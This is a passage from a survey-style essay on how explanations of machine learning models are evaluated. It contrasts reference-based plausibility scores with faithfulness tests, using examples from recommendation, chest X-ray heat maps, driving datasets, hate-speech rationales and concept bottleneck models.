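*Knowledge-grounded Natural Language Recommendation Explanation* (Colas, Araki and colleagues, 2023) uses product descriptions instead of reviews as reference texts, because reviews are subjective and new products have none. Its system, KnowRec, might explain a recommendation of the film *Paths of Glory* by stating that it is about a French colonel in the First World War and that Stanley Kubrick directed it. BLEU and ROUGE compare this explanation with the catalogue description. Product descriptions are probably more accurate than reviews, but they have even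 less to do with why the system recommended the item. Every user's explanation is compared with the same description, even if the system recommended the film to two users for opposite reasons.

Chen and colleagues also describe two scores that involve the recommender. The probability of necessity is the share of recommended items that drop off the list when the recommender ignores the features cited in the explanation. For example, if an explanation cites a hotel's location, the test removes the location data and runs the recommender again. The probability of sufficiency is the share of recommended items that stay on the list when the recommender uses only the cited features. Neither score requires a review, and both can change if the recommender is replaced.

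### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

In medical imaging, the explanation is usually a heat map of the regions that most influenced the classifier. A popular method, Grad-CAM, weights each of the classifier's final internal image features by how strongly the class score responds to it. Researchers then compare the map with an area a radiologist marked.

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a radiologist outlines a collapsed lung covering 30 squares of a grid, and the hottest part of a heat map also covers 30 squares, 24 of them inside the outline. Together the regions cover 30 + 30 − 24 = 36 squares, so the IoU is 24/36, or 0.67. Now suppose the classifier actually detects the chest tube, as in the hospital example, and a second heat map correctly marks the tube. This map covers 12 squares, two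 of them inside the outline, so its IoU is 2/(12 + 30 − 2) = 0.05. It scores far lower than the first map, even though only the second map shows that the classifier relies on the tube.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) introduced CheXlocalize, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to make the reference, and three others outlined them separately as a human baseline for the heat maps. The researchers measured IoU and the hit rate, which is the share of cases in which the map's hottest point falls inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven heat-map methods they tested, but its average IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% below.

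Low overlap can have more than one cause. The classifier was very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, but the heat map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Either the classifier was inferring the device from something else in the image, or the heat map did not show what the classifier used. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell whether the model or the heat-map method causes poor localization.

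High overlap is hard to interpret too, because many findings usually appear in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, drew a box around the hottest region of each map and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. For an enlarged heart, a box in the same position on every image was always correct. For the other seven findings in one large dataset, the two standard heat-map methods clearly beat the repositioned boxes on only two to four. Radiologists' own outlines from CheXlocalize passed a similar test on four to seven findings out of seven or eight, so the test can be passed.

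Qiu also measured faithfulness directly. The test covers one small patch of the X-ray at a time with the image's average grey, records how much the classifier's score changes, and calculates the rank correlation between those changes and the heat map. Qiu compared Grad-CAM and an older method, class activation mapping, with a new one called PACE. PACE multiplies the classifier's map by a second map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks to a separate model. These are the results for one classifier:

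| Heat map | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.1 | Correlation with the classifier's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 52.7% | 0.223 |
| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

The map that agreed best with radiologists was the least faithful to the classifier. This makes sense because the second model helps PACE find abnormal areas but does not influence the classifier's decision. Qiu therefore describes PACE as a tool for locating findings, not for explaining the model.

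The exact reversal in the table is not strong evidence. All three correlations are low, PACE's advantage in overlap disappeared under two other rules for drawing the box, and a different faithfulness measure did not rank the methods consistently across classifiers. But PACE had the lowest correlation on all three classifiers tested and on a second dataset.

Hospitals might still value heat maps as a warning, assuming that heat in an implausible place indicates a wrong prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two classifiers, each making 303,768 decisions on X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. For each heat map, they divided the share of heat that fell on the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. A result of 1 means the heat is spread evenly. For the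 better-localized classifier, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong detections.

At the hospital that supplied the training data, this heat-map measure ranked a correct detection above a wrong one 48.4% of the time, no better than chance, while the classifier's own confidence did so 64.6% of the time. In Vietnam, the measure did better than chance, at 61.8%, but confidence was again better, at 68.5%. Adding the measure to an error detector based on confidence never meaningfully improved the detector.

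These maps do depend on the classifier. When Chapagai and colleagues replaced its final layer with random weights, the new maps bore almost no resemblance to the old ones. This dependence was evidently not enough to make the maps useful for spotting errors. But that failure does not prove the maps were unfaithful, because a map can accurately show that the classifier relied on the heart region even when the classifier gets the heart's size wrong.

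Radiologists' outlines and reports are better suited to evaluating systems whose task is to describe the image. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the CheXlocalize outlines to test whether multimodal language models can locate a finding, and overlap with the outlines is a reasonable measure of that ability. Researchers usually score machine-written findings against the radiologist's report on the same X-ray. This score helps evaluate a report-writing system, but not a separate classifier like the one in the hospital example.

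### Reasons for how a car moves

In research on self-driving cars, *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced BDD-X, a dataset of 6,984 dashboard-camera videos with more than 26,000 described actions. The reference texts come from crowd workers who knew American driving rules. They watched the videos as if they were driving instructors and wrote down what each car did and why. A typical entry describes a car moving into the left lane because the school bus ahead is stopping.

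People drove the cars in these videos, and crowd workers guessed at the drivers' reasons. Researchers use those guesses to score explanations from a neural network, which makes its steering decisions differently. Kim and colleagues call the reference explanations "often rationalizations" and add that it is impossible to get a human explanation of what the controller was "thinking".

"Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles" distinguishes rationalizations, which justify an action afterwards, from introspective explanations, which depend on the system's internal state. The paper's system is meant to give introspective explanations. The network that controls the car gives more weight to some parts of each video frame, and the network that writes the explanation is made to attend to the same parts. In one version the two networks share a single attention map, and in another a penalty during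 training keeps two separate maps similar. A third version, built for comparison, has no such link.

The linked versions generally produced explanations closer to the crowd workers' reasons. This agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are introspective, because Kim and colleagues themselves call the workers' reasons rationalizations. The shared attention is better evidence because it connects the text to the controller. But one region of a frame may contain both a red light and a braking lorry, and attention to that region doesn't show which of them the controller responded to.

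*X-Blocks* (2026) describes BDD-X as a benchmark for explainable vehicles that many studies have adopted. Newer datasets mostly describe the scene in more detail. According to *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024), DriveLM has questions and answers about objects, situations and control instructions, while Rank2Tell adds a risk level for each object. These additions may help the references describe the road better without connecting them any more closely to the controller.

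Another dataset, BDD-OIA, uses 21 fixed explanations instead of free text. *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (2021) lists them beside the actions they are meant to explain, such as "Traffic light is red" and "Obstacle: person" for stopping and "Road is clear" for moving forward. Most of the explanations are simple facts about the scene. A network can learn both to report a red light and to stop, yet still stop because of the brake lights ahead.

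The SAX dataset comes closer to recording actual reasons. Its drivers gave a running commentary, which annotators combined with their own judgement to label how much each road user had influenced the driver, according to *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023). These labels are some evidence about the driver's decisions, but not about those of a neural network that learned to drive from the videos. The dataset is also small, with 491 driving sequences and a vocabulary of 34 words.

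### Highlighted words

In text classification, an explanation is often a set of highlighted words. For *HateXplain* (2020), Mathew, Saha and colleagues had people label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal and mark the words they based the label on. These marks are faithful as annotators' accounts of their own decisions, but when they are used to score a classifier's explanation, they show only which words a person would have used. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that posts labelled normal have no marked words, so the marks can't be used to score an explanation of why a classifier labelled a post normal.

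The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, collected seven datasets with human-marked evidence and kept two kinds of test apart. Its plausibility scores measure overlap with the human marks. Its faithfulness scores need no marks, because they change the input and run the classifier again. Let $m_y(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its original label $y$ for the text $x$, and let $e$ be the highlighted words. Then

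$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m_y(x) - m_y(x \setminus e), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m_y(x) - m_y(e),$$

where $x \setminus e$ is the text without the highlighted words. If a classifier is 90% sure that a post is hateful, 30% sure after someone deletes the highlighted words, and 85% sure when it sees only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

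Mathew and colleagues used both kinds of score and found that very accurate classifiers did not score well on either. They also found that training on the human marks reduced unintended bias against the groups the posts mention. Human marks can therefore help improve a classifier even where they are a poor test of its explanations.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports correlations between the two kinds of score on HateXplain, using graded weights for words instead of all-or-nothing highlights. Agreement with the human marks had a correlation of −0.28 with comprehensiveness and 0.57 with sufficiency. Under ERASER's definitions, this means explanations closer to people's marks tended to do worse on both deletion tests. The correlations are moderate at best and come from one dataset, but they are a reason not to substitute one kind of score for the other.

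The same paper also blurs this distinction in its instructions, which ask raters to score explanations from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for faithfulness. The raters see the post, the highlighted words and the predicted label. They can't delete a word and check whether the prediction changes, so their faithfulness rating can only be another opinion on whether the highlights look reasonable.

The table summarizes the main scores. "Indirectly" means that the model helps produce the explanation, but any model with the same explanation and predicted label would get the same score.

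| Field and score | Reference and who made it | What the score compares | Does the decision model enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation: BLEU, ROUGE, feature precision | Customer's review | Words or features | No |
| Recommendation: KnowRec | Catalogue description | Words | No |
| Recommendation: rating check | None | Tone and predicted rating | Only its output |
| Recommendation: necessity and sufficiency | None | Recommendations before and after removing features | Yes |
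| X-rays: CheXlocalize | Radiologists' outlines | Areas, or the hottest point | Indirectly |
| X-rays: Qiu's covering test | None | Heat map and changes in the classifier's score | Yes |
| Driving: BDD-X | Crowd workers' reasons | Generated and written reasons | Indirectly, if the networks share attention |
| Text: HateXplain and ERASER overlap | Annotators' marked words | Words | Indirectly |
| Text: ERASER deletion tests | None | Classifier's scores before and after deletion | Yes |

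## What agreement with a reference explanation measures

Most reference-based scores fail the model-swap test, so they can't measure faithfulness directly. But some systems consistently score higher than others, so the scores must measure something. Psychologists have a similar problem because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. Since the 1950s, they have developed ways to work out what a test measures.

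### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute, such as hostility or cheerfulness, that psychologists infer from test results. They imagine a Test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for predicting sweating, but not for showing that Test X measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. In the example, Test X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values. Anxiety is the better interpretation because a measure of ambition should correlate with those last three.

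Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguish the two kinds of evidence in this example. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same property. Discriminant validity is independence from measures of different properties, so a test can fail by correlating too strongly with one of them.

They also insist that the methods be independent, because every score partly reflects the method used to obtain it. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated each other on several traits. Their ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children seem to have rated their general impression of each classmate more than the separate traits.

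*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these ideas to computer systems. One of its examples is software that American health providers use to choose patients for extra care. The software is supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicts their future costs, because costs are on record. Black patients had cost less than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care, and they made up only 18% of the patients that one such system selected. Human-written explanations are a similarly convenient substitute for records of a model's reasoning, which are far harder for researchers to collect.

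Jacobs and Wallach warn that a measure's agreement with other unvalidated measures gives a false sense of security. Two crime-prediction systems that both count arrests as crimes will tend to agree, whether or not arrests are a good guide to crime. Similarly, if BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all ranked a set of explanations in the same order, that would prove little, because all three compare them with the same reference texts.

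If a reference-based score measured faithfulness, we would expect it to agree with tests that change the input and rerun the model. The evidence is mixed. The two kinds of score rose together in Yeo and colleagues' study, but they tended to conflict on HateXplain and in Qiu's X-ray study.

### Four things a score could measure

A system could score well because it perceives the input correctly, writes like the annotators, knows the correct label, or is persuasive. More than one of these reasons can apply at once, but they would produce different patterns of results.

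If a score measures correct perception, it should rise when a system adds a true observation and fall when it adds a false one, however the system words them. It should also agree with experts who check the text against the input. The Omni-Fake study offers some evidence of such agreement, since expert ratings that covered factual correctness correlated well with cosine similarity to the references. But a score based on a reference can't reward a true observation that the reference leaves out, and scores that compare wording are especially weak here, as Kabongo and Guigue found with BERTScore.

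Imitating the annotators' style should help a system most when the same annotators wrote both the training texts and the references, and its score should drop if other people write references for the same inputs. Dragar and colleagues saw something like this when their model overused comparisons with stickers and dolls and its score rose. As with the schoolchildren's ratings, part of the score comes from the method. This effect may be stronger when one language model writes the references and another checks the matches, since language models could share habits of wording and emphasis. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's categories to question the use of language models as judges in general.

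Even when their style is the same, people give different reasons for the same decision. In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues object to using a single reference explanation for this reason. In hate speech detection, for example, annotators with different backgrounds and values may label the same post differently and explain their labels differently. A single reference makes one of several valid views the standard. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting multiple explanations and checking them with experts in the field. They also want researchers to consider who is judging, because a layperson may find technical language convincing where a doctor would notice a mistake.

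More reference explanations would make the scores fairer to systems that make true but unusual observations, but the scores still would not measure faithfulness. If ten radiologists instead of one had described each collapsed lung in the hospital example, the hospital would have tested its language model better but still learned nothing about its classifier.

Annotators write most references to support the correct label, so having that label should help a system match them. If a score depends on having the label, giving it to the system should raise the score, and explanations of wrong verdicts should score much lower than explanations of correct ones. Dragar and colleagues' writer scored higher when it received the correct labels, which is direct evidence for the first effect.

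This can make explanations seem to improve when only the verdicts have. Suppose a system's explanations score 0.70 on average when its verdict is correct and 0.30 when it is wrong. If the developers raise its accuracy from 80% to 90% and change nothing about the explanations, the average goes from

$$0.8(0.70) + 0.2(0.30) = 0.62 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.9(0.70) + 0.1(0.30) = 0.66.$$

Comparing systems only on inputs that they all label correctly would remove this effect. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, cite a similar objection, that informally checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" only tests the model's accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to keep correct labels out of faithfulness tests, because people need explanations of a model's mistakes too. A faithful explanation of a mistake gives the reasons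 for the wrong answer, so it will probably disagree with a reference that supports the right one.

Reference-based scores seem unlikely to measure persuasiveness, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives as another name for plausibility. If they did, explanations with higher scores should convince more people even when the verdict is wrong. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive although its answer was incorrect, and such an explanation would usually score badly against a reference written for the correct answer. A reference therefore offers some protection against persuasive explanations of wrong answers, which human ratings may not.

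A study of fake product reviews shows how hard such ratings are to interpret. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), researchers first asked people how they recognise a fake. Among other things, people trusted short reviews in plain language and distrusted long, detailed ones. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for a language model, which labelled reviews and justified its labels using the same cues. A second prompt told a model to turn the result into a convincing and trustworthy explanation for shoppers. Then 166 participants compared these explanations with ones that highlighted words, and rated them on understandability, trust, persuasiveness and other qualities.

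The questions about any one quality agreed acceptably with each other (adequate convergent validity), but participants' answers did not separate the qualities well enough to treat them as different measurements (inadequate discriminant validity). One question about understandability asked which explanation made the AI's decision-making "more transparent", which participants had no way of knowing because they saw the explanations but could not test the model. It is also unclear whether the cues are any good. One person in the first part of the study had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned from the system's verdicts that they often weren't.

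### The argument against plausibility

Recent surveys, such as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues' *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), usually treat plausibility and faithfulness as separate criteria. Some researchers go further and argue that plausibility is a bad criterion for explanations of a model. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of a decision should describe how the model reached it.
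2. Researchers choose the reference without examining the model.
3. A model can use cues that people don't use.
4. Therefore, an accurate explanation of such a model will disagree with the reference and get a low score.

Premise 1 depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg add that the person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded that it is right. Designing a system to give plausible explanations means pursuing a different goal from the user's, which they regard as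 an ethical issue.

Premise 2 is true of nearly all the scores discussed so far, although the terminology can hide it. According to *Sparks of Explainability*, the first measures in the field compared explanations with a "ground truth" that was meant to show the model's exact rationale. In practice it was often an outline of the object in the picture. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* suggests that the words people marked in HateXplain could serve as "ground-truth explanations", although they show only the annotators' reasons.

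*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) gives an extreme demonstration of premise 3. Attackers can make tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, that cause a classifier to get it wrong. Wang and Wang reversed the method so that the changes helped the classifier. They tested it on an untrained copy of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, with random weights. It labelled 0.102% of the original images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and 99.956% of the altered ones. A trained copy labelled 72.230% of the originals correctly. The altered images look the same to a person, so the untrained network must have been using information that no human annotator would think to mark.

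Wang and Wang then consider what happens to a plausibility score in four cases:

| How the model decides | Explanation | Plausibility score |
|---|---|---|
| In a way that makes sense to people | Faithful | High |
| In a way that makes sense to people | Unfaithful | Low |
| In a way that makes no sense to people | Faithful | Low |
| In a way that makes no sense to people | Unfaithful | Uncertain |

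The researchers illustrate the third row, the conclusion of the argument, with a simple model that reads handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, the model multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It then chooses the digit with the highest total. The products show exactly how much each pixel contributed, so a heat map made from them is faithful by design. The heat maps scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution lies inside a box around the object.

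They then changed the weight of the pixel in the top left corner so that it added the same large amount $c$ to every digit's total. If $s_i$ is the original total for digit $i$, then

$$\arg\max_i\,(s_i + c) = \arg\max_i\, s_i,$$

so the model still chose the same digit every time, and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the corner now made the largest contribution, and the Pointing Game score fell from 100% to 0%.

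This example is weaker than it looks, because the corner adds the same amount to every digit's total and so doesn't affect which digit the model chooses. Someone who asks why the model chose a 7 instead of a 1 could reasonably call the corner irrelevant, and would be right to dislike a heat map that highlights it. The chest tube is a better example, because removing it changes the model's prediction, yet the heat map that marked it also scored badly.

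The opposite error is also possible. Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector would do well in the Pointing Game because edges tend to lie on objects, even though its output doesn't depend on any classifier.

This also makes plausibility a poor tool for finding faults. If a heat map looks wrong, the classifier may have used the wrong cue, or the explanation method may have misrepresented a good classifier. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, add that a heat map may look right because both the classifier and the explanation method failed. This happened in the hospital example, where the classifier relied on the tube and the text described the lung. Wang and Wang conclude that researchers should stop using plausibility as the only measure, and that implausible explanations may be the most useful because they can reveal that a model works badly.

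### The case for plausibility

*Unifying VXAI* also provides the best evidence that plausibility belongs in evaluation. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They list seven properties that a good explanation should have: plausibility, fidelity (their word for faithfulness), brevity, coverage, efficiency, similar explanations for similar cases, and stable results when someone repeats the procedure. They class plausibility and brevity as matters of human understanding and the other five as technical. Eighteen of the groups measure fidelity and twelve measure plausibility, with some overlap. On this view, a plausibility score is acceptable as long as nobody uses it in place of a fidelity score.

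One argument for including plausibility when evaluating explanations rests on the claim in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) that an explanation must be intelligible to be useful, and plausible to be intelligible. The first part is hard to dispute, but the second seems too strong if plausibility means agreement with human reasons. Grass is a poor reason for recognising a cat, but anyone can understand the explanation "The model called it a cat because of the grass", and a developer would find it very useful.

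Plausibility also makes sense for judging a text as a text. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) applies a marking rubric, an idea borrowed from education, to 26,000 explanations by people and six language models. When an explanation cites evidence, the rubric requires that evidence to be plausible and consistent with human reasoning. It leaves out fidelity because fidelity concerns the inner workings of AI models. The language models' weak explanations were mostly too wordy and rarely suffered from poor word choice. This finding is useful and requires no assumption about how the models reached their answers.

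Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a language model's explanation of its own answer as an argument for people to evaluate. A model might list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This suggestion is in tension with the paper's statement that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A doctor can check a claim about an X-ray by looking at the X-ray, whether or not the claim reflects the model's reasoning. The explanation needs to be faithful when the doctor uses it to decide how much to trust the model.

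The defence of plausibility scores is strongest when there is independent evidence that the model decides as people do. In that case, shown in the top half of Wang and Wang's table, a plausibility score correctly separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Researchers can sometimes create this situation by building artificial images in which only one shape determines the label. A model that labels new images of this kind almost perfectly must be using the shape, or something that always comes with it. A heat map that highlights the background is then probably wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues count tests against a ground truth towards both plausibility and fidelity, which is reasonable for artificial data like this but much less so for ordinary annotated photographs.

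Even then, the table oversimplifies a little. A model may recognise cats by their ears while the explanation cites their whiskers. Both are sensible ways to recognise a cat, and if the reference is an outline of the whole animal, an explanation citing either feature would get full marks, so an unfaithful explanation can still score well. Agreement is informative only if the reference is as specific as the claim about the model.

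Faithfulness has measurement problems of its own. In November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the deletion tests from the ERASER benchmark. Take the invented film review "The plot is awful and the acting is not good", which a classifier considers negative with a probability of 0.90. One explanation highlights "awful" and another highlights "not". These are invented but realistic results:

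| Highlighted word | Probability with only this word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Probability without this word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Awful" alone is enough for a negative verdict, while "not" alone indicates little, so sufficiency favours the first explanation. But "awful" is hardly necessary, because "not good" remains without it. "Not" is more necessary, so comprehensiveness favours the second.

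Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is simply wrong, because the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the purpose of the explanation can settle some of these questions. American lenders, for instance, must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and the rules for such notices narrow down what a good test would be.

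Measuring faithfulness is also difficult in practice. Wang and Wang found that blanking out random pixels lowered a classifier's score faster at first than blanking out the pixels Grad-CAM highlighted. They think this is partly because the scattered gaps make the image unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information about the model, so they would rather measure degrees of faithfulness than look for a perfectly faithful explanation.

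These problems make it harder to say how well reference-based scores agree with faithfulness, since the answer may depend on the faithfulness measure. But faithfulness measures still have an advantage over reference-based scores. All the measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare use the model's own responses, so replacing the model can change the result.

### How often researchers use each kind of evaluation

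Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major computer science conferences. One in three evaluated their method only on examples the researchers picked, and one in five tested it with users. These papers came out before language models made written explanations common, so the proportions may be different now.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a far larger collection and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read these and counted 128 that had tested an explanation method with people, or 0.7% of the total. They did not count papers that only compared explanations with human annotations, so a high reference-based score alone would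 not have qualified a paper.

The 0.7% is almost certainly too low, because the 253 papers don't include any that described a user study in the main text but used none of the search terms in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the share would be only about 7%. Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is much higher, but they looked only at new methods from leading conferences, so the two figures don't show a decline. The real share for recent papers is unknown but probably small.

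Neither review gives the number of papers that rely on reference-based scores. The closest figure is Dembinsky and colleagues' count of publications for each group of measures. Tests against a ground truth, which include artificial data as well as human annotations, came first with 119 publications. Tests that remove or alter the features an explanation marks as important came second with 75. These figures show how often researchers proposed a version of each test, not how often they used it.

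Studies with people can also be poor. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Such answers are ratings of plausibility, with the same limits as the ratings in the fake-review study.

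## Concept accuracy in concept bottleneck models

Most of the explanations discussed so far are produced separately from the decision, so they can describe the input correctly while the decision depends on something else. Researchers designed concept bottleneck models to prevent this. Such a model first predicts a list of named properties, called concepts, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Because the model uses this description of the input to compute the label, the description's accuracy might seem to be evidence about how the model works.

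In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks and tried it on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in the CUB photo collection from 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

The model has two parts. The concept predictor $g$ takes the image $x$ and gives a number for each concept, $\hat c = g(x)$. For a yes-or-no concept such as "red wing", the number usually lies between 0 and 1, like a probability. The label predictor $f$ predicts the label from these numbers alone, $\hat y = f(\hat c)$. This predictor is often a weighted sum, so anyone can look up how much "red wing" counts towards each species. Developers can train the two parts separately or together. If they train them together, they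 must choose how much weight to give correct concepts relative to correct labels.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. The jointly trained model misidentified the species in 19.9% of the bird images, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the X-rays, it did slightly better than the ordinary network.

### A score for the concept predictor

Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that agree with the annotations. For $n$ images and $k$ yes-or-no concepts, with annotated values $c_{ij}$,

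$$\text{concept accuracy} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{round}(\hat c_{ij}) = c_{ij}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Koh and colleagues' bird models scored about 97%. A model can do well on rare concepts by always answering "no", so some researchers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead.

Concept accuracy fails the model-swap test because its formula compares a description with a reference and does not include the label predictor $f$. A label predictor that relies on wing colour could replace one that relies on beak shape without changing the score.

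Low concept accuracy is still a worse sign here than it was for the hospital's text, because the label predictor does use the number called "red wing". If that number is unrelated to red wings, an explanation that cites the red wing is wrong about both the model and the bird. Accurate concepts are therefore necessary for a faithful explanation, but they may not be enough.

### Extra information in a concept value

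Concept values of 0.95 and 0.70 both round to "yes", but the label predictor can give different outputs for them. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name covers.

A hypothetical model has one concept, "red wing", and classifies equal numbers of photographs of three bird species, A, B and C. Its label predictor outputs A for concept values above 0.85, B for values from 0.50 to 0.85, and C for lower values.

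| Species | Red wing? | Concept value | Rounded value | Label | Label if someone enters the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 | 1 | A | A |
| B | Yes | 0.70 | 1 | B | A |
| C | No | 0.05 | 0 | C | C |

Every rounded value is correct, so concept accuracy is 100%. Label accuracy is also 100%. But wing colour can't separate species A from species B, so a model that used only the presence of a red wing would get at most 67% of the labels right. This model gets the remaining third right by using the gap between 0.95 and 0.70, which might come from the beak or the background. The explanation "species B, because of the red wing" is true of the bird but leaves out what distinguished it from species A.

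Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the surplus over the best accuracy possible from the true concepts, which is 33 percentage points here. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use information theory instead. Their score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

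where $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $I$ is the amount by which knowing a value reduces it. With three equally common species, $H(y) = \log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. The true answer about the wing supplies 0.918 bits and the concept value supplies all 1.585, so the leakage score is 0.667/1.585, or 0.42. As Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, nobody can then interpret the value as the probability that the concept is present. The 0.70 above is really a code for species B.

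Training makes this more likely when the concept list omits information the task requires. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and joint training may encode that information in the value called "tumour grade". In their experiments, removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

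### Correcting a concept

A person can test a concept bottleneck model by replacing a concept value and having the label predictor recalculate the label. This test is called an intervention, and a separate block of text does not allow it. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact can set its value to zero and see whether the arthritis grade changes. If the label predictor ignores bone spurs, the grade will stay the same. The result depends on how the model uses the concept, so a different label predictor can give a different result.

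The last column of the table shows an intervention that makes the label wrong. Someone confirms that a bird of species B has a red wing and changes 0.70 to 1. Although this information is true, the label changes from B to A.

Parisini and colleagues produced a much larger effect with two models trained on computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Both models had perfect concept accuracy, concept AUC and label accuracy. When every concept value was replaced with its true value, one model still got every label right, but the other's label accuracy fell by 67.4 percentage points, to 32.6%. That model's concept values had already been correct when rounded, so the replacement only rounded them.

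The researchers chose these two models because their ordinary scores matched, and the one that failed had been trained with very little weight on the concepts. The pair therefore shows that concept accuracy can miss severe leakage, but not how often it does. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and the accuracy lost through interventions ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

### Concept accuracy against leakage

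Having people label concepts is expensive, so some developers get the labels from foundation models (large general-purpose models). *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared four systems that do this with an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on human labels. The tasks were finding a red pill shape in generated scenes (Shapes3d), predicting the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes (CelebA), and identifying birds (CUB).

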